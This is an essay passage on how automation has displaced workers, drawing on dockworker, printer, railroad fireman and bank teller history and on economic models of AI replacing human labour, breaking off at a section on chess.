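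The market for control would not protect employees either. Defenders of shareholder control see it as an advantage that owners can close a plant or change a company's direction without its workers' agreement. An insurer that kept its human claims handlers when AI was cheaper could become a takeover target for that reason. Takeovers, which helped owners regain control from managers, could therefore speed up the replacement of other employees.

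The comparison with AI also depends on what managers were like. They grew up in the same society as the owners, often held shares themselves, and needed courts to enforce their contracts. They wanted money, so owners could influence them with stock options. An AI system doesn't need wages or a pension, so its owners would have to rely on specifying its goals. That would work better than stock options if the system reliably followed their intentions, and much worse if it didn't. The owners of 1932 could also withstand a mistake that took fifty years to correct, because the managers who displaced them mostly ran the companies much as owners would have.

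## What job guarantees protected on docks, railroads and newspapers, 1930s–1990s

AT&T's operators had little say in whether machines replaced them. American dockworkers, printers and railroad firemen had more bargaining power, because their unions could stop ships, newspapers and trains. They won job guarantees, some of which lasted a whole working life. Employers mostly kept these promises, but the occupations of newspaper printer and locomotive fireman still disappeared.

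This could happen because job guarantees may protect different things. A guarantee protects *persons* if it secures the income of current workers, *posts* if it requires that some human hold the role, and *decisions* if it gives people an actual say in the outcome.

Suppose the insurer in the earlier example had promised each of its 40 claims handlers a job until retirement. It could have kept that promise and still had no human handlers after ten years. A rule that the department must always employ 40 human handlers would also have preserved jobs for future applicants. To protect the handlers' decisions as well, the insurer would have had to give them the time, information and authority to change the outcome of a claim.

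Dockworkers, printers and railroad firemen could influence decisions about their work, such as how many people did it, how fast, and with which machines, but they never decided where ships sailed or what newspapers printed.

### The West Coast docks

Before shipping containers, longshoremen loaded and unloaded ships piece by piece. On the Pacific coast, they gained a lot of control over this work after a general strike in 1934. According to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, they struck repeatedly to keep the load in each sling below 2,100 pounds. They usually worked in crews of eight, and four worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards.

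Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), gave up most of this control in October 1960. *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* (ILWU Local 19, 1960) allowed employers to change working methods, bring in labour-saving machines and direct the work. No rule could force them to hire "unnecessary men". If the two sides disagreed about how many people a new method needed, employers could use their own number during the grievance procedure. The union kept the right to object to unsafe or exhausting work, and general cargo gangs still needed at least four men in the ship's hold.

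In return, the employers paid $29 million into a fund over five and a half years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) explains that the fund would top up wages if new methods reduced a man's hours, and would pay for early retirement. The agreement also prohibited layoffs due to mechanization. But these benefits went only to the fully registered men of 1960, "minus attrition", and not to probationary workers or later recruits. The employers could also withhold up to $13,650 from the fund for each day of an unauthorized strike, which gave the union a reason to avoid strikes, its main source of influence.

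More than a third of the members who voted opposed the deal. One critic was Eric Hoffer, a longshoreman and well-known writer. Carlsson reports that Hoffer said his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" the conditions it had inherited. He was defending posts on behalf of people too young to vote on the agreement.

For several years the men hardly needed the wage guarantee, because the Vietnam War and a busy port brought plenty of work. In 1966 the fund still held $13 million. The union paid $1,200 to each of about 10,000 full-time longshoremen, and the next agreement had larger retirement bonuses but no weekly guarantee. Carlsson estimates that the first agreement had saved the industry about $200 million. By that estimate, the fund returned about 15 cents of each dollar saved, although the men also got wage increases.

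The longshoremen had given up the weekly guarantee just before they needed it. Containers spread quickly in the late 1960s, and a crane could now lift at once the cargo that a gang used to move piece by piece. The number of ILWU longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the West Coast fell 31%, from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that restrictions on hiring softened the effect on the regular workforce.

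### The strike of 1971–72

In July 1971, 15,000 longshoremen began a strike that closed the Pacific ports for a total of 134 days. When the ILWU and employers made their 1960 agreement, they had not foreseen that an employer could have a container packed at a warehouse miles from the dock, often by members of another union, the Teamsters. The ILWU wanted that work for its own members. It also objected to "steady men", skilled workers whom one company employed almost permanently, because it wanted its dispatch halls to decide who worked where.

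The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* describes the settlement, which guaranteed fully registered (Class A) men 36 hours' pay a week and probationary (Class B) men 18. Employers also agreed to pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports. A federal judge struck down the tax about three months later, and another ruling reduced the union's claim to container work. An arbitrator let companies keep their steady men but limited each man to 22 days a month. In 1973 the employers promised again not to cut the registered workforce except by attrition.

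The strike therefore gave individual workers better protection, and extended it to those on probation, but it failed to secure the new inland jobs that containers had created.

The East Coast union, the International Longshoremen's Association, instead resisted automation. It eventually won a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours to containers. In 2005, a tax on containers was still paying New York longshoremen whom the technology had supposedly displaced, according to Levinson (2012), in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*. Both the union that cooperated and the one that resisted ended up with payments to existing workers.

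Pay for the West Coast dockworkers who stayed rose much faster than prices. *Base Wage Rates Improved by 182% Over 20 Years* (1998), from the employers' Pacific Maritime Association, puts average Class A earnings at $17,650 in 1977 and $82,049 in 1997, an increase of 365%, while consumer prices rose by about 165%. The dockworkers also kept a lot of bargaining power. When a few hundred office clerks went on strike at Los Angeles and Long Beach in 2012, thousands of dockworkers refused to cross their picket lines, and the dispute affected about $1 billion of trade a day. A much smaller workforce can evidently keep its influence if the organization can't operate without it.

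### New York's printers

For nearly a century, newspaper printers used the Linotype, a keyboard machine that cast each line of text in hot metal. By the early 1960s, computers could produce tape that set type with far less labour. Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012) describes how the New York printers' union, known as Big Six, fought over this change. The union's strike began in December 1962, lasted 114 days and shut down seven newspapers. The printers won higher pay, a shorter week and a share of any savings from the tape machines, but the publishers won the right to install them.

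In the mid-1960s, the printers won a veto over any new automation equipment. Within months, TIME's *Newspapers* reported that the publishers already regretted it. The veto protected the printers' say in decisions more directly than anything the dockworkers had.

But the printers' veto depended on their ability to stop the papers from publishing. TIME's *The Press* reported at the time that The New York Times had practised for a strike by hiring 350 typists and producing a few hundred copies of an edition without printers. When Big Six struck the Daily News in May 1974, it discovered that the paper could print two million copies a day without the union's members.

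That July the union agreed to let the Times and the Daily News automate completely. In exchange, 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes got job security, 810 of them at the Times. TIME's *The Press* reports that members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* dates the last Times edition set on Linotype to 2 July 1978. The paper had been using 160 of the machines.

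The Times honored the job guarantee for decades. In 2012, 38 years after the vote, one covered printer was still on the payroll. But the contract had made it very hard for the union to bring young printers into the composing room, so no one was in line to replace him.

### What lifetime guarantees were worth

The Washington Post signed a similar contract in 1974. About a fifth of the printers with regular positions took a buyout at once, which left about 800 printers. The American Postal Worker's *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003) describes what happened to them next. The Post offered more buyouts every two or three years, and it had about 500 printers by October 1980, when it printed its last Linotype page. They had learned to cut out strips of film and paste them onto pages, a job that computers later took over as well. The last printers accepted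 severance packages soon after their contract expired in late 2000.

These printers kept their incomes through two changes of technology, which is an achievement because most people whose trade disappears get much less. Dertouzos and Quinn (1985), in *Contractual responses to structural changes in labor markets*, studied how daily newspapers adjusted to the new machines and found that displaced workers were likely to get some compensation where they had long-term contractual relationships with their employer.

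A guarantee could still fail if relations with the employer broke down. In Detroit, six unions struck two newspapers in 1995 and ended the strike in February 1997, but the papers refused to take back their members, including about 90 compositors with lifetime guarantees. In 1998 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, ruled that the newspapers had provoked the strike illegally and ordered them to reinstate the remaining workers with back pay. CWA, the communications workers' union that the printers had joined, then announced a ten-year contract that offered those with guarantees $70,000 each to retire early.

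A job guarantee also cannot outlast the employer. In 2009, the Boston Globe's management told its largest union that the paper could not survive unless it ended lifetime job guarantees, and threatened to start closing it down (Fox News, 2015).

### The fireman without a fire

Railroad firemen began with a national agreement that protected their posts, which the dockworkers and printers never had. On a steam locomotive the fireman kept the furnace burning. He also watched the track and signals from the left side of the cab, because the engineer sat on the right. A diesel engine has no furnace, so only the lookout task remained.

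In 1937 most US railroads agreed to put a fireman on almost every diesel locomotive. Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), a panel President Reagan appointed to examine the dispute, recounts the history. When the railroads signed, they owned 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, so the promise cost them very little. Six of the nine railroads on the negotiating committee had no diesels. After a six-day strike, a 1950 agreement kept the rule with few exceptions. By 1959 the railroads had replaced steam with diesel, and the rule had become very expensive.

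The railroads argued that on freight trains the head brakeman also rode in the cab and could watch the left side. The union said firemen were vital to safety. A presidential commission spent 13 months on this and other questions and concluded in 1962 that thousands of firemen were unnecessary. It noted that Canadian railroads were already running freight trains without them. The union rejected the report, and in August 1963 Congress prevented a national strike by sending the dispute to binding arbitration. TIME called this the first arbitration Congress had imposed in peacetime.

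About 30,000 jobs were at stake. In November the arbitrators let the union choose up to 10% of the freight and yard crews in each district to keep a fireman. The railroads could remove the other firemen's posts, on terms that depended on how long each man had worked.

| Length of service | Treatment under the 1963 award |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 years | Dismissal with severance pay |
| 2 to 10 years | Kept on, unless the railroad offered a comparable job with a five-year guarantee; anyone who refused could be dismissed with severance pay |
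| More than 10 years | Kept on until death, retirement, resignation or dismissal for cause |

Men who had not worked recently, or who had worked only part-time, got less.

The award expired in 1966, and the union argued that the railroads now had to fill any vacancy. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed in *Bangor and Aroostock R. Co. v. Brotherhood of Loc. F. & E* (1966). It held that firemen with long service had a right to their jobs for the rest of their working lives, but that the railroads had permanently abolished the vacant posts. The railroads therefore did not have to replace the protected firemen when they left.

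The award worked only partly through attrition, although the court described it that way. The railroads cut the number of firemen by about 18,000 in roughly two years, far too fast for retirement alone to explain, and paid about $36 million in severance. Many of the younger men evidently lost their jobs outright, and only about 1,200 firemen accepted other positions.

### How the post lasted until 1985

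Railroads began hiring firemen again. A 1972 agreement, summarized by the United Transportation Union, required each railroad to train firemen as locomotive engineers, which gave the job a purpose that did not depend on steam. The agreement also set seniority rules for new recruits.

In 1985 the railroads and the union reached a national agreement that would have let an arbitrator decide whether to abolish the fireman's post. The committees for conductors, brakemen, engineers and the other crafts approved it, but the firemen's committees rejected it by 46 to 43. Reagan's panel then sided with the railroads and recommended removing the remaining 5,000 or so posts by attrition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. The post had by then lasted longer than most careers, nearly fifty years from the first diesel agreement.

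### Why incumbents could agree to give up the posts

In all three industries, long-serving workers usually got better protection than those who would have followed them. Workers' consent varied much more. The printers approved their contract almost unanimously, but a large minority of longshoremen voted against theirs, and the firemen's union went to court to overturn the 1963 award. In *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Chicago, B. & Q. R.*, Judge Holtzoff (1964) noted that both sides had accepted gradual attrition in principle. They disagreed about which men should have security and how much.

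Attrition appeals to both sides because it limits what the employer pays without harming most of the workers who vote on the deal. Suppose a company no longer needs a 45-year-old printer. If it promises to employ him until he is 65, it will pay 20 years of unnecessary wages. If it promises to keep his post, it must replace him when he retires, and then replace each successor. The company might gladly pay him a bonus to accept the first promise instead. He loses nothing by accepting, unless he cares about the trade or the people who would have entered it.

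Employers were also more willing to protect workers' jobs than to give workers a say in decisions. In the early 1960s, the Southern Pacific Railroad practically guaranteed to keep all its telegraphers until they died or retired. The telegraphers' union then demanded a veto over job cuts at 33 other railroads. TIME's *Public Policy* describes a ruling in a related dispute as a stunning setback for that campaign.

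Attrition also weakened the unions that had agreed to it. The printers' national union had around 120,000 members in the late 1960s and about 45,000 in 1986, when it merged into a larger union. Each retirement left fewer members to defend the guarantee, strike, or bargain over the next machine. The dockworkers still had enough members in a position to stop trade, which is probably why their pay and influence held up better.

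The young people who never became printers or firemen may have found other good jobs, as most young women did after AT&T automated its exchanges. But they did not get the say over crew sizes and machines that older workers had, because the unions had already traded much of it away.

### What kept some posts alive

The railroad fireman's job shows that a post can survive for decades after a machine removes its main task. At first, an agreement from the steam age and the threat of a strike protected the job. Later, railroads kept it to train engineers. That training may have been the most valuable part, since a junior post that produces experienced people can be worth keeping even if a machine could do its work today.

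Some jobs also survived because part of the work still needed a person. In the 1963 dispute, both sides agreed that passenger trains still needed firemen as lookouts, so nobody wanted to remove them from those trains.

Several states also protected posts through "full-crew" laws, which set a minimum number of people on a train. The Supreme Court held that the 1963 award did not override these laws, so railroads in those states had to keep the required crews until the legislature changed the law. Agreements can protect posts too. Trains' *UP, union reach agreement to maintain two-person crews on much of railroad* (2023) reports that Union Pacific agreed that year to keep two-person crews on much of its network.

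Public employment is another possible explanation, because a government printer does not lose its customers to a cheaper rival. Washington's printers' union, founded in 1815, had members with steady work at the Government Printing Office even in severe recessions, and it still had contracts there in 2003. The union survived as an organized group of workers, but by then its members no longer did the kind of work its founders had done.

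None of this shows that workers who keep their jobs also keep their influence. A fireman on a diesel could warn the engineer about a red signal, but the 1962 commission thought that freight trains would run just as safely without him. If the commission was right, very few outcomes depended on his presence. The influence firemen had over the railroads came mostly from their ability to strike together.

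### The part that competition played

These guarantees lasted partly because they covered most of the competing employers. The ILWU bargained for the whole Pacific coast, and Big Six had contracts with all the main New York papers. On the railroads, a national settlement usually set the pattern for smaller companies too, according to the National Mediation Board (1964), the federal agency that handled railroad disputes. An employer could not easily undercut its closest rivals by using fewer people, because the same rules applied to all of them.

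Employers outside these arrangements often moved first. The nonunion Los Angeles Times rushed to install typesetting computers while New York's papers were still arguing about them. On the Florida East Coast Railway, 11 unions of workers who did not run the trains went on strike in January 1963. By October the company was running a limited service with replacements and employees who had not joined the strike, and it was still operating in mid-1964. Other employers saw from such examples what was possible, and unions saw that a strike might not stop the work.

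Some people clearly lost their jobs to competition, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. Seven New York newspapers stopped publishing during the 1962–63 strike, and four of them later closed for good. One of the four, the Herald Tribune, came back from the strike with 92,000 fewer daily readers and an annual payroll more than $1.2 million higher. Tom Wolfe, a reporter there, blamed the union's stubbornness. But several of the papers were already weak, and television was taking their advertising. The rivals that benefited included the surviving newspapers, which still employed union printers, and television stations, which needed no printers.

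Longshoremen lost work to inland warehouses where Teamsters packed containers, which the longshoremen's union, the ILWU, did not control. San Francisco's waterfront also lost most of its trade by the mid-1970s, mainly to places such as Oakland that had more room for containers. Because the ILWU represented the dockworkers at both ports, its contract could still cover work that moved to Oakland, but not work that moved to the inland warehouses.

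New competitors were less of a threat to job guarantees in these industries than they might be in office work. A company trying to avoid the ILWU or the firemen's agreement would have needed a harbour or a railroad. A new insurer needs capital, a licence and access to the same AI systems to compete with an insurer that has made promises to its claims handlers. A guarantee at one company would therefore be easier to undercut in office work. Guarantees that protected posts rather than current workers would be the most vulnerable, because their cost would never fall as people retired.

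## Bank tellers and the economics of who gets replaced, 1970s–2026

Few American bank tellers had job guarantees like those of the printers and longshoremen, yet there were many more tellers thirty years after the first cash machine arrived. Economists therefore often use tellers to show that a machine can take over a job's main task without eliminating the job.

The first automated teller machine (ATM) at a US bank appeared in 1969, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. There were about 100,000 by 1990 and eventually about 400,000. They gave out cash and took deposits, two of tellers' most common tasks. In 2011 President Obama mentioned ATMs as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with fewer workers.

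*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) found that the number of teller jobs had not fallen. In the average urban market, a branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more, and the number of urban branches grew by 43%. The tellers' work changed too. They handled less cash and spent more time selling financial services, especially to small businesses, whose needs a machine often couldn't meet.

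These figures imply that the number of urban tellers fell slightly rather than staying level. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, banks would need 54% more branches to employ the same number of people. With only 43% more, they would have had about 93 urban tellers in 2004 for every 100 in 1988.

Bessen doesn't reconcile the two numbers. Rounding could account for much of the gap, because if the true averages were 19.5 and 13.4, branches would have had to grow by only 46%. His claim about teller jobs also covers the whole country, not just cities. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) adds that total bank employment fell through the 1990s, during the savings and loan crisis, and then recovered. He calculates that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2% a year after 2000. A small fall in urban tellers between 1988 and 2004 would be consistent with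 all of this.

It is harder to know how many of the new branches existed because of ATMs. Conversable Economist points out that many states relaxed their limits on bank branches in the 1980s and 1990s. If banks would have opened all the new branches anyway, then without ATMs they would have employed 143 tellers for every 100 in 1988, instead of 93. In that case, the machines removed just over a third of the jobs, even though teller employment stayed roughly level.

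### When customers stopped coming to the branch

The number of tellers has since fallen substantially. The table combines figures from the University of Michigan's Ford School, the blog Econlife (2015), Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These sources may not count tellers the same way, so small differences between rows mean little.

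| Year | US bank tellers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | just under 300,000 | University of Michigan's Ford School |
| 1985 | 500,000 | Econlife |
| 2002 | 527,000 | Econlife |
| 2010 | about 600,000 | University of Michigan's Ford School |
| 2018 | 472,000 | Brookings |
| 2023 | 340,820 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2025 | 339,200 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

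Oks (2026) argues in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that mobile banking removed the need for the branch itself. ATMs took over part of the teller's work, but customers still had reasons to visit branches and banks still had reasons to open them. Once people could pay in a cheque by photographing it with a phone, many of them stopped visiting, even though tellers might have been as useful as ever to those who came in.

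The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* gives much the same explanation. Teller jobs used to grow because banks opened branches, but the number of branches is now falling as people bank online. The bureau also expects fewer tellers in each branch, because newer ATMs can issue debit cards and video kiosks let one teller serve customers in several places. In Bessen's period, new branches made up for the drop in tellers per branch, but now both numbers are falling.

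The timing fits Oks's argument but doesn't prove it. The number of full-time tellers rose from 274,000 in 2000 to 342,000 in 2007, the year Apple released the iPhone, according to FRED's *Employed full time* series. But the financial crisis began at about the same time, and the pandemic later kept customers away from branches.

Banks can make most of the remaining cuts by attrition. The bureau expects banks to fill about 26,800 teller vacancies a year until 2035, while the number of jobs falls by about 4,500 a year. To reduce jobs at that rate, banks would need to leave only about one vacancy in seven unfilled.

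In *Vanguard Chief Economist*, Schickling (2026), an economist at the investment company, still describes AI and jobs as being in an "ATM phase". He may be right, but for tellers that phase ended when customers no longer needed bank branches. Nobody could have predicted this by listing which of a teller's tasks a machine could do.

### Why most automation has been partial

Bessen thinks tellers are typical. Among the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Machines had taken over some of the tasks in many others.

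Partial automation can increase employment if people buy enough of what has become cheaper. During the nineteenth century, power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. Mills had to sell 50 times as much cloth to keep the same number of weavers at work, and they sold more than that. In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10%. By the same arithmetic, if that tenth still took as long as before, customers would have to buy ten times as much of the service to keep everyone in work.

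Bessen's statistical results for 1980 to 2013 are also fairly reassuring. Employment grew about 1.7% a year faster in an occupation with average computer use than in one with none. Some of this growth came from taking over the work of other people in the same industry, as when graphic designers with desktop publishing software took over work from typesetters. Even with these losses subtracted, average computer use was associated with employment growth about 0.45% a year faster. The period ended well before AI could do much office work.

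Bessen's count of occupations is less reassuring than it looks, because it separates automation from obsolescence. Telegraph operators also disappeared, but he attributes that to falling demand for telegrams. He also treats self-service, such as an airline's ticket kiosk, as moving work to the customer rather than automating it. By these definitions, phones might have eliminated many tellers' jobs without automating the occupation. The distinction is useful for studying technology, but a teller whose branch has closed is out of work in either case.

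### Displacement and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a more general account based on tasks. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* summarizes their 2019 version. That version includes a *displacement effect*, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, and a *reinstatement effect*, in which innovation creates new tasks that people do comparatively well. Automation can also raise productivity, which increases demand for goods and so for the workers who help make them.

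Suppose a simplified economy has 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each. Workers do 60 of them, so they receive 60% of all income. If machines take over ten of those 60, the workers' share falls to 50%. Total wages still rise if the machines increase the economy's output by more than 20%, because half of the new output is then more than 60% of the old.

For people's share of tasks to return to 60%, the economy would need 25 new tasks, all done by people, so that they did 75 out of 125. Nothing in the model makes new tasks appear at that rate. When automatic switches replaced telephone operators, young women who would have taken those jobs could still become typists, but general-purpose AI might be able to do many new tasks as soon as somebody thinks of them.

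Automation's effect on a job depends on which tasks it removes, as well as how many. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) treats every job as a bundle of tasks that need different amounts of expertise. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with the difficult exceptions. Fewer people are qualified for that work, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software does the most expert part instead, more people are qualified for what remains, and wages can fall while employment rises.

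ATMs took over the least expert part of bank tellers' work, so tellers should have gained, and perhaps some did for a while. But the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, which uses job advertisements, reports that the newer roles emerging from the teller's job paid nearly $70,000 a year in the early 2010s and pay about $52,000 now. Roles that demand more skill can therefore lose pay, though these still pay more than the median teller's $43,030.

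### The last human task

Partial automation can also make the remaining human work more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor as saying that improving one set of tasks "almost necessarily" raises the economic value of the others. Autor's main example was Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

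*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) considers production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin the product. The quality of a task is the share of the product's value expected to remain after it, so 0.9 could mean a 10% chance of a mistake that makes the product worthless. Multiplying the qualities of all the tasks gives the expected output.

If five tasks are each done at a quality of 0.9, output is 0.9⁵, or 0.59 of its maximum. If machines take over four of the tasks and do them at 0.99, output rises to 0.86, even though the remaining person works no better than before. Raising the quality of that person's work by 0.01 also now adds 0.0096 to output instead of 0.0066, which is 46% more, because mistakes in the other tasks are less likely to spoil the product.

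This raises the value of both the person and a better replacement by the same 46%. If a machine that can do the last task at 0.95 becomes available, output with no people is 0.91. The firm has a reason to buy the machine unless it costs more than the person's wage plus the value of the extra output.

The person can lose bargaining power even before such a machine exists. The next table assumes that nobody else could do the last task and leaves out the cost of the machine.

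| Best machine for the last task | Output if the person leaves | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.86 |
| Quality 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Quality 0.90 | 0.86 | nothing |
| Quality 0.95 | 0.91 | nothing (it gains 0.05) |

When no machine can do the last task left to a person, that person can shut down production by walking out, much as the longshoremen could. A machine that can do the task removes most of this power, even if it is noticeably worse than the person. The person may keep the job, in which case a count of jobs would show no change. Gans similarly warns that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the firm's alternative to the worker improves at the same time as the worker's contribution.

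People may also improve, since someone with only one task left has more time for it. If the person in the example improved from 0.9 to 0.96, output would be 0.92, and the 0.95 machine would no longer be better. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, the usual measures of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

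The person who benefits might not be the one who held the job before. In Kremer's model, firms with the best workers on every other task offer the most for a good worker on the last one. A firm with excellent machines would therefore want the best person it could find, and might replace an average employee with someone better.

### A rule based on cost

Kremer's model explains what a task is worth but not which members of an organization a manager would replace. The cost rule in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, a July 2026 paper by Bonny Banerjee and Shreya Singh, does address that choice. It gives a task to AI when

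C′ + λR′ < C + λR

where C′ and C are the costs of the AI and the person, R′ and R are their risks, and λ is how much the organization cares about risk. The AI's risk combines unreliable work, breaches of regulations and damage to the organization's reputation.

Suppose the insurer from the start pays $30 to process a claim with a human handler and $5 with AI. It expects mistakes to cost another $3 per claim with the handler and $26 with AI, mostly in fines. The totals are $33 and $31, so the insurer gives the work to AI. If a stricter regulator raised the expected fines for AI by $3 per claim, AI would cost $34 and the insurer would return all the claims to the handler.

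Everything changes at once because the model assumes linear costs and unlimited capacity. Banerjee and Singh acknowledge that nonlinear costs or capacity limits could make the change gradual.

The comparison itself is close to common sense. Most of the paper's predictions about who loses out depend on an assumption about how costs grow, which has three parts:

- Making AI more capable raises its cost no faster than additional skill raises a person's pay.
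- The cost of training an AI system becomes negligible per use as more organizations use it.
- AI managers become more expensive towards the top of a hierarchy no faster than human managers do.

The part about training costs is the easiest to accept. If a system costs $100 million to train, each customer's share is $1 million with 100 customers but only $10,000 with 10,000. One insurer's decision to use AI can therefore lower the cost for the next. The part about capability is less certain, since many AI systems get better results by working longer on each problem, which costs more. Banerjee and Singh call the whole assumption a premise of their model rather than a universal fact.

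In this calculation, highly skilled workers can be more vulnerable to replacement than less skilled ones, because their pay rises with skill until they cost more than an AI agent of a given ability. But the calculation keeps a worker's risk the same at every skill level, so more skilled workers cost more without making fewer mistakes. In a job where skill prevents expensive mistakes, the result could easily be the opposite.

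Middle managers can also be especially likely to be replaced. They cost more than the people below them, so the organization saves more by replacing them. The most senior managers cost even more, but their decisions carry more legal and reputational risk. Whether the pressure to replace people is strongest in the middle depends on how quickly cost and risk rise from one level to the next.

The paper also considers a rule that people must do at least some fixed share of the work. If every person costs more than an available AI agent, the organization gives people exactly that share. A law requiring an insurer to use human handlers for 10% of claims would then keep 10% of the work for people. The law would protect jobs, but the insurer would have no reason to give those handlers the claims where their judgment mattered most.

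In the paper's model, automated work also never returns to people if AI keeps getting cheaper while human costs and the organization's constraints stay the same. This is a much weaker claim than permanent disempowerment, because a legislature or a board could change those constraints. The model leaves out political and legal responses.

### Which member of the team?

*Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* reaches different conclusions because it assumes that AI and people cost the same and work equally well. In its model, a manager wants to stop people from slacking. She sees only whether the project succeeds, so she promises each worker a bonus if it does. The workers act one after another, and each can see whether the person before them made an effort. An AI agent always makes an effort, whatever anybody else does.

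Suppose three people work on a project that succeeds 80% of the time if all three make an effort, 40% if two do, 20% if one does and 10% if none do. Effort costs each person 1, in the same units as their pay.

If the last worker slacks, the chance of success drops by 40 percentage points, so he needs a bonus of 2.5 to make effort worthwhile. If the middle worker slacks, the last worker notices and gives up too, so the chance drops by 60 points and a bonus of 1.67 is enough. If the first worker slacks, everyone after him gives up, so he needs only 1.43. Each worker's threat to stop working helps motivate the people before him.

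An AI agent breaks this chain. If it replaces the middle worker, the first worker knows his slacking will no longer spread, so he needs a bonus of 2.5 instead of 1.43. The table shows the manager's expected costs when she permanently replaces the worker in one position and everybody knows about it.

| Whom AI replaces | Expected bonuses | AI's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.48 | 0 | 4.48 |
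| First worker | 3.33 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Middle worker | 4.00 | 1 | 5.00 |
| Last worker | 3.33 | 1 | 4.33 |

Replacing the worker at either end saves money, but replacing the middle worker costs more than having no AI at all. The manager can save more by varying whom she replaces from one project to the next, so that no worker knows whether an AI agent will come after them. In the paper's best strategy, the last worker is the most likely to be replaced, and the manager may sometimes leave the AI idle. The first and middle workers earn more than without AI, and the last worker's bonus stays the same.

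A manager who replaced her most expensive employees could therefore be making a mistake, even if AI did each of their jobs just as well. But the middle worker is safe only because the manager can't see who is making an effort. If an AI system could watch the team and tell her, she would not need the workers to keep an eye on each other. The middle worker is also protected because he can react by withholding his effort, not because he has good ideas about the project. The dockworkers got their influence the same way, though he has no union to help him use his.

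### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer fears of complete replacement with *comparative advantage*, the principle that people can have useful work even if machines are better at everything, because the division of tasks depends on how much other work each must give up to do them. *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?* (Gans, 2025) applies this principle to automation. In this version, robots can do any task, but they do only those for which they have a lower opportunity cost than people.

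Suppose an insurer's AI agent can assess 100 claims or call 50 customers in an hour, and a person can assess two claims or call four customers. The AI is faster at both. But in the time it takes to make one call, the AI could assess two claims, while a person could assess only half of one. If the insurer has a limited amount of AI, it should have the person make the calls. An hour of human calls frees the AI to assess eight more claims, whereas the person could have assessed only two in that hour.

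The person has work, but the wage may be very low. The AI could make the same four calls in just under five minutes. If an hour of AI costs $200, the insurer will pay the person at most $16 an hour, because above that it would be cheaper to rent more AI. If the price of AI falls to $20 an hour, the most the insurer will pay falls to $1.60, even though the person's comparative advantage hasn't changed.

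Wages therefore depend largely on whether AI stays scarce. If its supply is fixed and demand is high, its price could stay high, and people could earn good wages doing the work there isn't enough AI to do. Gans criticizes such models for the "Lump of AI" fallacy, which presumably means treating the amount of AI as fixed. If companies can keep adding computing capacity cheaply, the ceiling on wages keeps falling.

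Comparative advantage guarantees the person work only under certain conditions. A minimum wage above the ceiling would leave them with no job, though removing it would leave them with a job that paid $1.60 an hour. Employing somebody also takes time and money for training, supervision and handovers of the kind Demirer and colleagues modelled, which can outweigh the benefit of comparative advantage.

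Comparative advantage does not protect people's influence. It determines who phones customers and who assesses claims, but not who sets the insurer's policy on flood victims. It could even move people away from decisions, if that is where using AI saves the most. A person can have a real job explaining decisions to customers, and do it very well, without ever changing one.

### People and horses

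In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that people's role in production might shrink the way the role of farm horses did when tractors arrived. For a long time new machines had created more work for horses. Railways, for example, needed them to haul goods to and from stations. Then engines became small and cheap enough to do that hauling too.

Comparative advantage did not save farm horses from being replaced by tractors. There must always have been some farm job that was not worth tying up a tractor for, but a horse's work was no longer worth its feed. Farmers could mostly reduce their herds gradually by breeding fewer horses, a kind of attrition.

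The usual objection to comparing people with horses is that horses owned nothing and could not vote. People can own shares in the companies that replace them, tax those companies, or pass laws that reserve certain work for humans. They are also each other's customers, and some will pay more for a human teacher or nurse. These are good reasons to doubt that people would end up like horses, unable to meet their basic needs in a much richer economy.

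If employers no longer need people's labour, ownership and the vote are weaker reasons to expect people to keep their influence. Ownership helps only those who own something, and workers whose main asset is their ability to work would find it worth much less. Autor and Thompson believe that an end to the scarcity of labour would challenge democratic stability as well as the distribution of income, and they propose that rich countries start hedging against a fall in the value of human expertise. If they are right about democracy, votes could become less reliable just when people have to depend on them.

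## Do people still improve the team? Tests from chess to 2026

Researchers can test for complementarity by giving the same task to people alone, to a machine alone, and to the two together. People and the machine are complementary if the pair does better than either alone. If the pair does better than the person but worse than the machine, the employer gained by buying the machine but now loses quality by keeping the person.

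### Chess players and their computers

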